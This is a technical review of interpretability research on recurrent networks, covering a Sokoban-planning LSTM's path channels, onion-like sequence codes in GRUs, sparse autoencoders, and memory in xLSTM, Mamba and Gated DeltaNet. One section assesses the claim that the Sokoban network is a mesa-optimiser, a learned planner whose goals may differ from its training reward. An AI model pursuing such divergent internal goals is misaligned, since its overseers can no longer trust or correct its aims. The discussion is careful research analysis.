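The 2024 probes combined 192 values per square, from both states in all three layers. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that many single channels of the hidden state could be read directly as parts of the plan. They inspected all 96 channels and sorted them by hand:

| Channels | What they represent at a square | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | A later push of a box from this square, in one direction | 20 |
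| Agent movement | A later move of the agent from this square, in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Later moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's next move | 8 |
| Entity | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unclear | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. A channel may represent its direction with negative values, and may store its values up to two squares away from the square they describe. After correcting for these shifts, the researchers could compare each channel with the board.

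Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, while others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes cross the same square at different times. If one box will cross it to the right and another will later cross it downwards, a long-term channel holds the downward push while a short-term channel holds the rightward one. The active "right" channel keeps the input gate of the short-term "down" channel closed. After the first box has passed, that gate opens and the downward push enters the short-term channel. Unit 1150 in Lakretz and colleagues' English model similarly controls when the number units can store a new value.

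The network relies much less on its forget gates than on its other gates. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the forget gates with their average at the first tick of every step, the solve rate fell by only 2.7%. Doing the same to the cell state lowered it by 21.3%, and doing it to the hidden state, the candidate, the input gate or the output gate left the network unable to solve any level.

The network therefore keeps most of its plan by rewriting it from the previous hidden state, like the single unit that could hold one bit with its forget gate closed. Guez and colleagues had also found that a gated network with no cell state scored nearly as well as the LSTM version.

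### Building and pruning a path

The encoder that reads the board is linear, so its two layers and the weights into a gate combine into a single 9 by 9 kernel. The kernel shows directly how the board's colours affect the gate. Many of these kernels activate path channels near boxes, targets and the agent, which gives the plan its starting points.

Other kernels extend the path. Suppose a box stands in column 2 of an open row and its target is in column 6. The box must be pushed right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The encoder might first mark column 2 and column 5, where the first and last pushes begin. A forward kernel then passes activity from column 2 to column 3, and a backward kernel passes it from column 5 to column 4, which completes the route.

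Turns need kernels between channels for different directions, for example from "right" to "down". These have smaller weights than the kernels for straight lines, so the network tends to go straight until something blocks the way.

Without a stopping signal, the straight kernels would continue past both ends of the row and mark column 6 (beyond the last push) and column 1 (behind the box). The encoder and the channels that mark targets add negative values that cancel this spillover. Walls also produce negative values, which keep impossible pushes out of the plan.

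The extension kernels also carry negative values along a path, so a failed route can disappear after it has formed. On a 20 by 20 level, the network built a route backwards from the target, and the route went straight at a fork and hit a wall. The value at the wall square became strongly negative. Forward kernels carried this value back along the route towards the target, which weakened the branch at the fork and allowed another branch to grow. When the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

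The researchers repeated this change, from -1 to 1, at points in 512 levels where a path had suddenly weakened beside a negative square. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, including competition between routes. However, the change both removes a negative signal and adds a positive one, which could support the path by itself. Setting the value to 0 would be a better test of the pruning account because it would only remove the negative signal.

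### One box with two equal routes

When a box and its target are at opposite corners of an open area, the box may be able to go down and then right, or right and then down. Taufeeque and colleagues followed the network through such a level. During the first step, the "down" and "right" channels had similar values at the box's square, and both routes were visible. Straight and turn kernels extended the routes from the box and from the target.

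The two directions then competed at the box's square. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another through negative weights, while each channel reinforces itself. This can turn a small lead into a clear choice. In a simplified example, each update sets a channel to 1.2 times its own value minus 0.5 times its rival's. If "down" starts at 1 and "right" at 0.9, they reach about 0.65 and -0.19 after four updates, so the gap between them grows from 0.1 to about 0.84.

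In the real network, the tie broke in favour of "down" during the second step because the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more strongly than the "right" channels do. The extension kernels then spread the result along the routes and stabilised the downward one. Deleting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active, so the network needs those connections to select one route in this level.

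The network must also convert the box's route into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so one kernel copies the "down" path from a box channel to an agent channel and shifts it up by one square. Agent channels also build a route from the agent to the box. The next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it over the whole board, where the output layers read it. After the agent moves, the encoder detects its new position and cancels the completed part of the plan.

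### Clearing and changing channels

To test whether path channels store the plan between steps, Taufeeque and colleagues cleared a channel's previous value and recomputed the channel from the observation. The channel could still respond to the board and to uncleared channels. On medium levels, clearing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Clearing a random set of 37 path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't alone explain the difference.

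A channel can be important even if the drop in this test is small. The agent's move depends almost entirely on the next-action channels, but they are among the other 37 because the network can recompute them from the rest of the plan.

The researchers also changed channel values to make the agent choose a different move in 10,000 situations. They compared the results with the 2024 probes:

| What they changed | Success (%) |
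|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
| Box and agent movement channels | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box movement channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent movement channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect it. The results for agent movement fit this explanation well, but for box movement the gap is under 4 points and the error ranges overlap slightly. The probe scores also match those in the 2024 paper, so they may come from different situations.

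The 2024 study's 82.5% is a best-case rate, which counts a success if the probe could produce any of three alternative directions. The study used this measure because the network often resists pushes that would trap a box. The average success rate for a single chosen direction was 49.3%. The 2025 test also counted any alternative move as a success, so its 86.3% doesn't measure how often the researchers could steer the agent in a chosen direction.

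### Larger boards and other training runs

If the network builds long plans by passing activity from square to square, the activity may fade before it reaches the other end of the path. Suppose each square passes on 0.8 of its value. After 15 squares, only 3.5% remains. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share to 0.96, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so the activity grows as it travels.

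Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on boards larger than those used in training. Its output layers only accept 10 by 10 boards, so the researchers used small probes on the last LSTM layer to read off the next move. The network solved a complicated level at 20 by 20 squares but failed on the 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions. On the 40 by 40 version, its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Scaling the recurrent kernels by 1.2 let the network solve that version and raised the largest zig-zag level it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25.

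The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but in its detailed results the success came at 1.2. At 1.4, the plan for the 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere became chaotic.

The experiment supports the claim that long plans fail because their signals fade. It is weaker evidence about the plan extension kernels in particular, because the scaling covered all the kernels that carry hidden values into the layers. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well.

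Taufeeque and colleagues then examined four more networks trained from different random starts. They labelled channels automatically by how well each one predicted later moves. This method found 21 to 31 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each of the five networks. Every network had similar extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition between directions. On the original network, the automatic labels for box and agent channels matched the manual ones with an F1 score of 73.7%, so the counts are approximate. The clearing and steering results above come from the original network alone, so the causal account is less general than the pattern in the weights.

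### How much of the network this explains

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have partly reverse-engineered the network. They can't explain when it switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

The 21 unlabelled channels may also hold part of the plan. Linear regressions predicting each channel's values from the current board and future moves had an average correlation of 0.40 for the unlabelled channels, compared with 0.16 when using the board alone. The combined path channels reached only 0.48, so they are less distinct from the rest than the labels make them appear.

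The kernels are also less tidy than the account. The clearest pictures of path extension come from averages over many kernels and gates. Most of the individual kernels shown for downward paths don't have the ideal pattern, although many have a shifted version or one with an extra square or two. The averages show a common tendency but don't explain what every weight does.

The grid made this analysis much easier. A researcher can place a channel over the board and check whether its active squares form a path. Because the same weights apply at every square, the researcher can use one small kernel to explain how the path grows anywhere on the board. A language model's units aren't arranged on a grid like this, and its state doesn't keep the words of a sentence in fixed positions. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that an ordinary LSTM might learn a different algorithm.

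In the 2024 study, a probe also decoded a plan from a feedforward network that had learned Sokoban, with an F1 score of 84.5%. This network formed its plan within a single pass and did not improve it from step to step, so recurrence seems to matter more for refining a plan over time than for representing one.

### The claim of a learned optimiser

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Its goals might differ from what its training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their Sokoban network shows that mesa-optimisers exist.

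They point to its planning process and to what they regard as a learned value function in the path channels. Targets add positive values to a path, obstacles add negative ones, and stronger paths override weaker ones. These values don't exactly match the training reward, which falls by 0.1 points with each move, because path strength doesn't directly measure route length.

To test this, the researchers loaded two unfinished routes into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares from the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. It seems to favour a route that connects soon and strongly. This is usually the shorter route, because a path grows by only about one square per layer.

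Their 2024 study gives a reason to doubt the claim. In it, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this, because they had not found a value for each plan and the benefit of extra time did not track the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm.

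The 2025 results weaken part of that objection because they show two plans existing at once and a mechanism that chooses between them. But a fixed preference for "down" decided the tie between equal routes, and the choice between unfinished routes depended on how quickly and strongly each one connected. Neither result shows the network comparing predicted outcomes, as the 2024 definition requires.

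The network comes closer to meeting Bush and colleagues' definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. Pruning a path that runs into a wall is a simple form of evaluation. The evidence for a separate learned goal is weaker, since ignoring path length could be a side effect of how paths grow. Adding a false target signal at an empty square would be a more direct test, showing whether the same kernels build a path there and whether the agent pushes a box along it.

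## Limits on complex sequences and in larger recurrent models

The Sokoban network was easier to interpret than most because many of its channels each represented a move in one direction at a known square. A network can instead use the same units for several properties, or record an item's place in a sequence by the size of the value it stores. Either arrangement can mislead a researcher who looks for one unit or one direction per property.

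### Several properties in the same units

Suppose a layer has only two units and needs to represent three properties, A, B and C. For each property that is present, it adds a vector to its state:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

A later layer can test for a property by taking the dot product of the state with that property's vector and checking whether the result is above 0.25. If only A is present, the results for A, B and C are 1, -0.5 and -0.5. If A and B are both present, they are 0.5, 0.5 and -1. The test fails only when all three are present, because the vectors then cancel, leaving the same state as when none is present. Two units are enough if all three properties rarely occur together.

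The first unit's value changes with all three properties. But setting it to 0 erases A completely, while B and C still give results of about 0.75, so ablation would make it look like a unit for A alone. Closing the first unit's forget gate also erases A, but no setting of the two gates can erase B and keep C. This illustrates why Radford and colleagues expected gated networks to favour one unit per concept.

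### A code that stores position as size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a stranger code in GRUs. They trained the networks to read one to nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30, and repeat them in order after a marker. During repetition, the network received its previous output as input at each step. The GRUs had 48 to 1,024 units, with five training runs for each size and a million training sequences.

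The code is easiest to see with two symbols and a single number. Let A count as 1 and B as -1, and shrink each new symbol to 0.4 times the scale of the one before. The sequence A, B, B becomes

$$1 - 0.4 - 0.16 = 0.44.$$

The sign gives the first symbol, because the later ones cannot add up to more than 0.67. The network outputs A, receives it as the next input and subtracts 1, which leaves -0.56. The next symbol is therefore B. Adding back 0.4 leaves -0.16, so the last symbol is also B. Only numerical precision limits how long a sequence one number can store this way.

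A linear probe can't decode the third symbol from this number. When the eight possible three-symbol sequences are sorted by value, their third symbols alternate between A and B, starting with A, so no single threshold classifies more than five of the eight correctly. But the third symbol is easy to change, since adding 0.32 always turns a final B into an A.

With 30 symbols, each symbol has its own vector, and the symbol's position in the sequence determines the vector's length. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. They offer it as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode every concept as a direction.

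Csordás and colleagues had first tested more conventional guesses. If each position has its own set of directions, it should be possible to rotate the state so that separate coordinates hold separate positions, then swap in one position's coordinates from another run. They trained such a rotation, and the swap worked in GRUs with 512 or more units. They then looked for directions that held pairs of neighbouring symbols. This worked with 256 units and about half the time with 128, but neither method worked at the two smallest sizes.

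The gates suggested another explanation. In a GRU with 64 units, the gates that let in new content closed gradually and nearly in unison, so each symbol entered at a smaller scale than the last. In a GRU with 1,024 units, they closed sharply at different times, which left separate units for separate positions. To test the new guess, the researchers replaced symbol $x$ at position $j$ with symbol $y$ by adding a scaled difference:

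$$h' = h + s_j\,(E_y - E_x), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b.$$

Here $E_x$ and $E_y$ are vectors learned for the two symbols. Each unit has its own learned values of $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$, and the GRU's own weights stay fixed. The table gives accuracies in percent:

| Units in the GRU | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the sequence | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
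| Swapping directions for positions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swapping directions for pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Adding a scaled difference | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 2 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe that peels off symbols | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The scaled difference test changes one symbol at a time, which is easier than the position test, where each symbol had a 50% chance of being swapped. But the test for pairs also changed one symbol at a time, and it still failed in the small networks. Accuracy fell to 21% when the researchers switched off the exponential part of the scale and fixed the linear part, so the shrinking scale matters. The probe with a hidden layer also failed, so ordinary nonlinear probes don't necessarily solve the problem. The successful probe identifies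 the strongest symbol, subtracts it at the right scale and repeats.

Adding a scaled difference also works on the large GRUs, although they keep positions in separate directions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a mixture of decay rates can imitate gates that close one after another. So the success of this intervention doesn't by itself show that a network uses an onion code. The case that the small GRUs use one also depends on the failure of the linear methods.

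To check whether those failures occurred because the linear methods can't handle small networks, the researchers trained GRUs that did not receive their own output while repeating. Swapping pairs worked 95% of the time in these GRUs at 64 units.

The same check weakens their explanation of why onion codes arise. They point out that a linear code needs a separate direction for every combination of symbol and position (the paper says 300, but multiplying gives 270), which is hard to fit into 64 units. Yet the 64-unit GRUs without feedback repeated every sequence correctly, apparently with a linear code, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation. Feedback must also matter, because it lets the network remove one symbol before it reads the next.

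Csordás and colleagues did not test LSTMs. They chose GRUs because a GRU has one state to intervene on instead of two, and they only suspect that LSTMs benefit from the same code. An LSTM cell could hold this code. With a forget gate of 0.4 and an input gate of 1, the retention products, which set the scale of each stored symbol, would be 1 for the latest symbol, 0.4 for the one before it and 0.16 for the one before that. The 0.16 would mark that symbol's position, although a retention product that low would normally suggest a fading memory.

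The code is also suited only to reading a list from one end to the other, since a network can't use it to jump straight to the fifth item. Networks are therefore unlikely to use it for information that must be retrieved at an unpredictable time, such as whether a subject is singular or plural.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating properties that share units. It is a small network trained to rebuild a state $s$ as a sum of a few learned vectors:

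$$s \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i.$$

The vectors $d_i$ form a dictionary, usually with more entries than the state has coordinates, and training keeps most of the amounts $a_i$ at 0. In the two-unit example, a dictionary with three entries could recover A, B and C, although neither unit represents any of them alone. An onion code would be harder to decode because a symbol that occurs at positions 2 and 3 adds the same vector twice at different scales. The autoencoder would output one total amount for that symbol, and the researcher would have to work out the positions.

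Sparse autoencoders became popular for transformers, and researchers have since applied them to newer recurrent models. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) cites earlier work on two such models, Mamba and RWKV, but mentions none on classic LSTMs. Studies of LSTMs may still exist, since that discussion concerns newer designs.

### What changes in xLSTM

Newer recurrent models still shrink an old state and add to it, but they change the form of the state and the range of the gates. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, designed two new kinds of cell. One of them, sLSTM, stores single numbers as before but allows exponential gates, so the input gate can be far larger than 1. A second stored number, $n$, keeps the output in range by adding up the weights:

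$$c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t, \qquad n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\, \frac{c_t}{n_t}.$$

Before the output gate acts, the result is an average of past candidates, each weighted by its input gate times its retention product.

Pöppel and colleagues wanted cells that could revise what they had stored. In one test, the network scans a list of vectors and returns the number attached to the one most similar to a reference vector. Suppose the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate is $e^{10 \times \text{similarity}}$. A vector with similarity 0.5 and the number 0.8 gets a weight of about 148. If the next vector has similarity 0.9 and the number 0.3, its weight is about 8,103, and the weighted average of the two numbers becomes 0.31.

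In this example, the old write has a retention product of 1 but less than 2% of the total weight, so in sLSTM the retention product has to be read together with the later input gates. An ordinary LSTM, which did badly on this test, can also replace an old value by closing its forget gate. However, it first has to detect that the new vector is a better match.

Recorded gate values are also easy to misread. Exponentials can become too large for the computer to represent, so the program rescales $c$ and $n$ by the same factor, which leaves $h$ unchanged. In the example, the rescaled forget gate is 0.018, although the real one is 1. Someone who recorded the rescaled value would wrongly conclude that the cell had erased its contents.

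The other kind of cell, mLSTM, stores a matrix. At each step it computes two vectors, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and writes their outer product, a matrix that contains every product of an entry of $v$ with an entry of $k$:

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, v_t k_t^\top.$$

To read the memory, the network multiplies the matrix by a query vector $q_t$. Before normalisation, step $j$ contributes

$$\Big(\prod_{m=j+1}^{t} f_m\Big)\, i_j\,(k_j \cdot q_t)\, v_j.$$

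This is the unrolled sum for an LSTM cell with one new factor, the match between key and query. The retention product still applies, and so does the half-life formula when the forget gate is constant. Colouring a text by the value of one memory cell is less useful here, because a single entry of the matrix mixes many writes and its effect depends on the query. Even a write that remains in the matrix at full strength has no effect if no later query matches its key.

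The gates in mLSTM don't receive the layer's previous hidden state. As in the most restricted model of Levy and colleagues, each write therefore depends on the layer's inputs, not on what the memory already holds. In a deep network, this helps only within a layer, because the inputs to higher layers already contain information from earlier words.

This restriction makes the memory easier to unroll, but it also limits what the network can compute. On parity, the task of telling whether a string has an odd number of 1s, ordinary LSTMs and sLSTM scored 1.0 on a scale where 0 is chance. mLSTM scored 0.04 and Mamba 0.13. The test strings were longer than those in training. The result fits the proof by Merrill and colleagues that recurrent networks can compute less when their gates can't read the hidden state.

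In language modelling, the matrix memory more than made up for this. After training on 15 billion tokens, a network with only mLSTM cells reached a perplexity of 13.43, compared with 13.70 for Mamba and 14.25 for a transformer of similar size. An LSTM in a comparable modern design reached 26.01. Adding exponential gates lowered this to 17.70, and replacing most of the cells with matrix cells lowered it further to 13.48.

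Little of this performance depended on gates that respond to the text. Perplexity was still 13.95 when the input and forget gates were constant, with forget gate biases ranging from 3 to 6 (half-lives of about 14 to 280 tokens). A spread of fixed time scales seems to account for much of the performance, as it did in the language model that Mahto and colleagues trained.

Pöppel and colleagues attribute the ordinary LSTM's poor predictions of rare words to its limited storage. Limited storage may not be the only cause, because Mahto and colleagues improved the prediction of rare words by changing time scales alone.

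### Other ways of forgetting

Gated DeltaNet, another design with a matrix memory, removes some old content before it writes:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the forget gate and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term with a minus sign erases part of what the memory already holds under the new key. If two keys of length 1 have a dot product of 0.6 and $\beta_t$ is 0.5, the second write removes 18% of the value that a query for the first key would have recovered, even if the forget gate is 1. The product of the forget gates is therefore only an upper limit on how much of an old write survives.

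Mamba is a state-space model, which updates its state by an almost linear rule with coefficients that depend on the input. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, give an expression for how a past write decays between steps $s$ and $t$:

$$\exp\Big(a \sum_{k=s+1}^{t} \Delta_k\Big).$$

The number $a$ is negative, and the model computes the step size $\Delta_k$ from its input. The decay is again a retention product, with $e^{a\Delta_k}$ as the forget gate. If $a$ is -1, a step size of 0.01 gives a half-life of 69 steps, and a step size of 0.1 gives a half-life of 7 steps. The step size also multiplies the new write, so Mamba forgets more whenever it writes more, much like an LSTM with coupled gates.

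Sunku Mohan and colleagues also claim that Mamba can't adapt its time scale to each input. That conflicts with their own expression, in which the step size changes with the input.

### Replacing a single write

Young adapted the sparse autoencoder to matrix memories. Each dictionary entry, or atom, is an outer product of two vectors, so it has the same form as one write in Gated DeltaNet. The test replaces the model's own write at one position with the most active atom and lets the model continue. It then compares the model's final word probabilities with the originals using KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical.

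The main tests used one of the 16 separate memories, or heads, in each of three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion weights. The atom changed the output less than deleting the write did at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions tested. Young repeated the test on all 15 heads with active atoms in the middle layer, and the average was 89.3%.

Disturbing the output less than deletion does is only weak evidence that an atom matches the write it replaces. In the earliest layer tested, the median change in output was 2.07 with the atom and 2.82 with no write, so the substitute still disturbed the output considerably. In the middle layer, the median was 0.40 with the atom, 1.09 with no write, and 2.02 with a random atom of the same strength. The atoms clearly capture something about the writes, but approximate them only roughly.

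It also isn't clear how much the matrix form helps. Young trained a conventional sparse autoencoder on the same memory and reduced each of its atoms to the nearest outer product. The two methods scored 91.3% and 91.4%.

Young also derived a formula for how an added write changes a word's score at a later step:

$$\Delta \text{score} \approx \Big(\prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t} \alpha_s\Big)\,(a \cdot q_t)\,(b \cdot u).$$

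The atom, written at step $t_0$, consists of the vectors $a$ and $b$. The query at step $t$ is $q_t$, and $u$ is the word's vector in the output layer. Across eight atoms, this formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured changes. It contains no fitted numbers, so this is good evidence that the retention product measures something real in this memory.

The formula did much worse when Young used it to plan new edits. It correctly predicted whether the word's score would rise or fall in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but accounted for only 6% of the variation in the size of the change. Stronger edits, written at three positions in a row, made a target word appear in all 300 continuations when the model had first ranked that word between 100th and 1,000th, up from a third before the edit. Over all four groups of target words, the rate was 25.0% of 1,200 trials, or 300 successes,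 so the edit apparently never worked in the other three groups.

The atoms also depend on how the autoencoder is trained. When Young trained new dictionaries from different random starts, the numbers of atoms in two broad groups varied by only 4% to 12%, but fewer than 1% of the atoms had a close match in another dictionary. Separately trained LSTMs also had their number units in different places, but here the language model was the same every time. A label such as "the atom for proper nouns" therefore applies to one dictionary, and another equally good dictionary may divide the same memory differently.

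Results on other designs were mixed. In Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, atoms beat deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. But the formula's predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average change, and the edits had no effect on generated text. Young describes Mamba-2's writes as matrix-shaped in one place and as diagonal in the tests, which makes these results harder to interpret. On RWKV-7, the atoms scored at about chance, although Young writes in the discussion that they beat deletion there too.

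### Circuits that are not enough alone

An interpretable write to memory is only one step in a computation. Sunku Mohan and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning groups of internal dimensions that together carry out a task, in a Mamba model with 130 million weights. They chose some groups using an autoencoder and others using linear probes. They used ablation to test whether each group was necessary and patching to test whether it was sufficient.

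| How they chose the circuit | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Linear probes | 0.55 | 0.42 |

They conclude that no circuit was sufficient alone and that Mamba's behaviour comes from several circuits working together. This is plausible, but a low sufficiency score could also mean that they left out part of a circuit. The paper doesn't give a formula for either score, so it's hard to say how far 0.58 is from success. Unlike the usual kind, their autoencoder compresses 768 values into 230, which gives it less room to separate properties that share dimensions.

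The study also measured how much the dimensions involved in different facts overlap. In the last layer, each fact's set contained roughly three-quarters of all the dimensions, so two random sets of that size would have about 63% of their combined members in common. The sets for two unrelated facts had 65% in common, only slightly more than chance. For facts of the same type, the overlap was 72%, which is better evidence that related facts share dimensions.

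### Size and method

Some failures are unrelated to network size. Contextual decomposition assigned credit incorrectly in LSTMs with a single unit, and the results of a fixed-point analysis depend on which input the researcher holds constant. In the repeat task, linear methods failed on the smallest GRUs but worked on the largest, contrary to the usual concern that larger networks are harder to interpret.

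The clearest failure on a larger model came in Young's tests of Qwen3.5-4B, which has about five times as many weights as the main model. Atoms beat deletion at only 48% of 600 positions, or about chance. Poor reconstruction wasn't the cause, since the autoencoder had rebuilt the larger model's memory more accurately than the smaller one's. Young attributes the failure to the training objective, which rewards rebuilding the whole memory rather than matching individual writes. If so, the failure is a limit of the method. The test also used a different layer and head from those in the smaller model, so it can't isolate the effect of size.

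The typical similarity between the best-aligned group of atoms and the model's own writes fell as model size increased, from 0.262 at 0.8 billion weights to 0.152 at 4 billion and 0.085 at 27 billion. However, similarity may be a poor predictor of whether an atom can replace a write, because the two were practically uncorrelated in Mamba-2.

The method also had some effect in the model with 4 billion weights. In another layer of that model, Young amplified features that were active at the ends of sentences, and the number of line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens. A similar attempt with proper nouns, in the layer where replacement had failed, had no effect on capitalised words.

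Researchers have mostly not measured how size affects interpretability in the LSTM family. Pöppel and colleagues trained xLSTMs with more than a billion weights, but they compared performance and didn't examine what individual memories represent.
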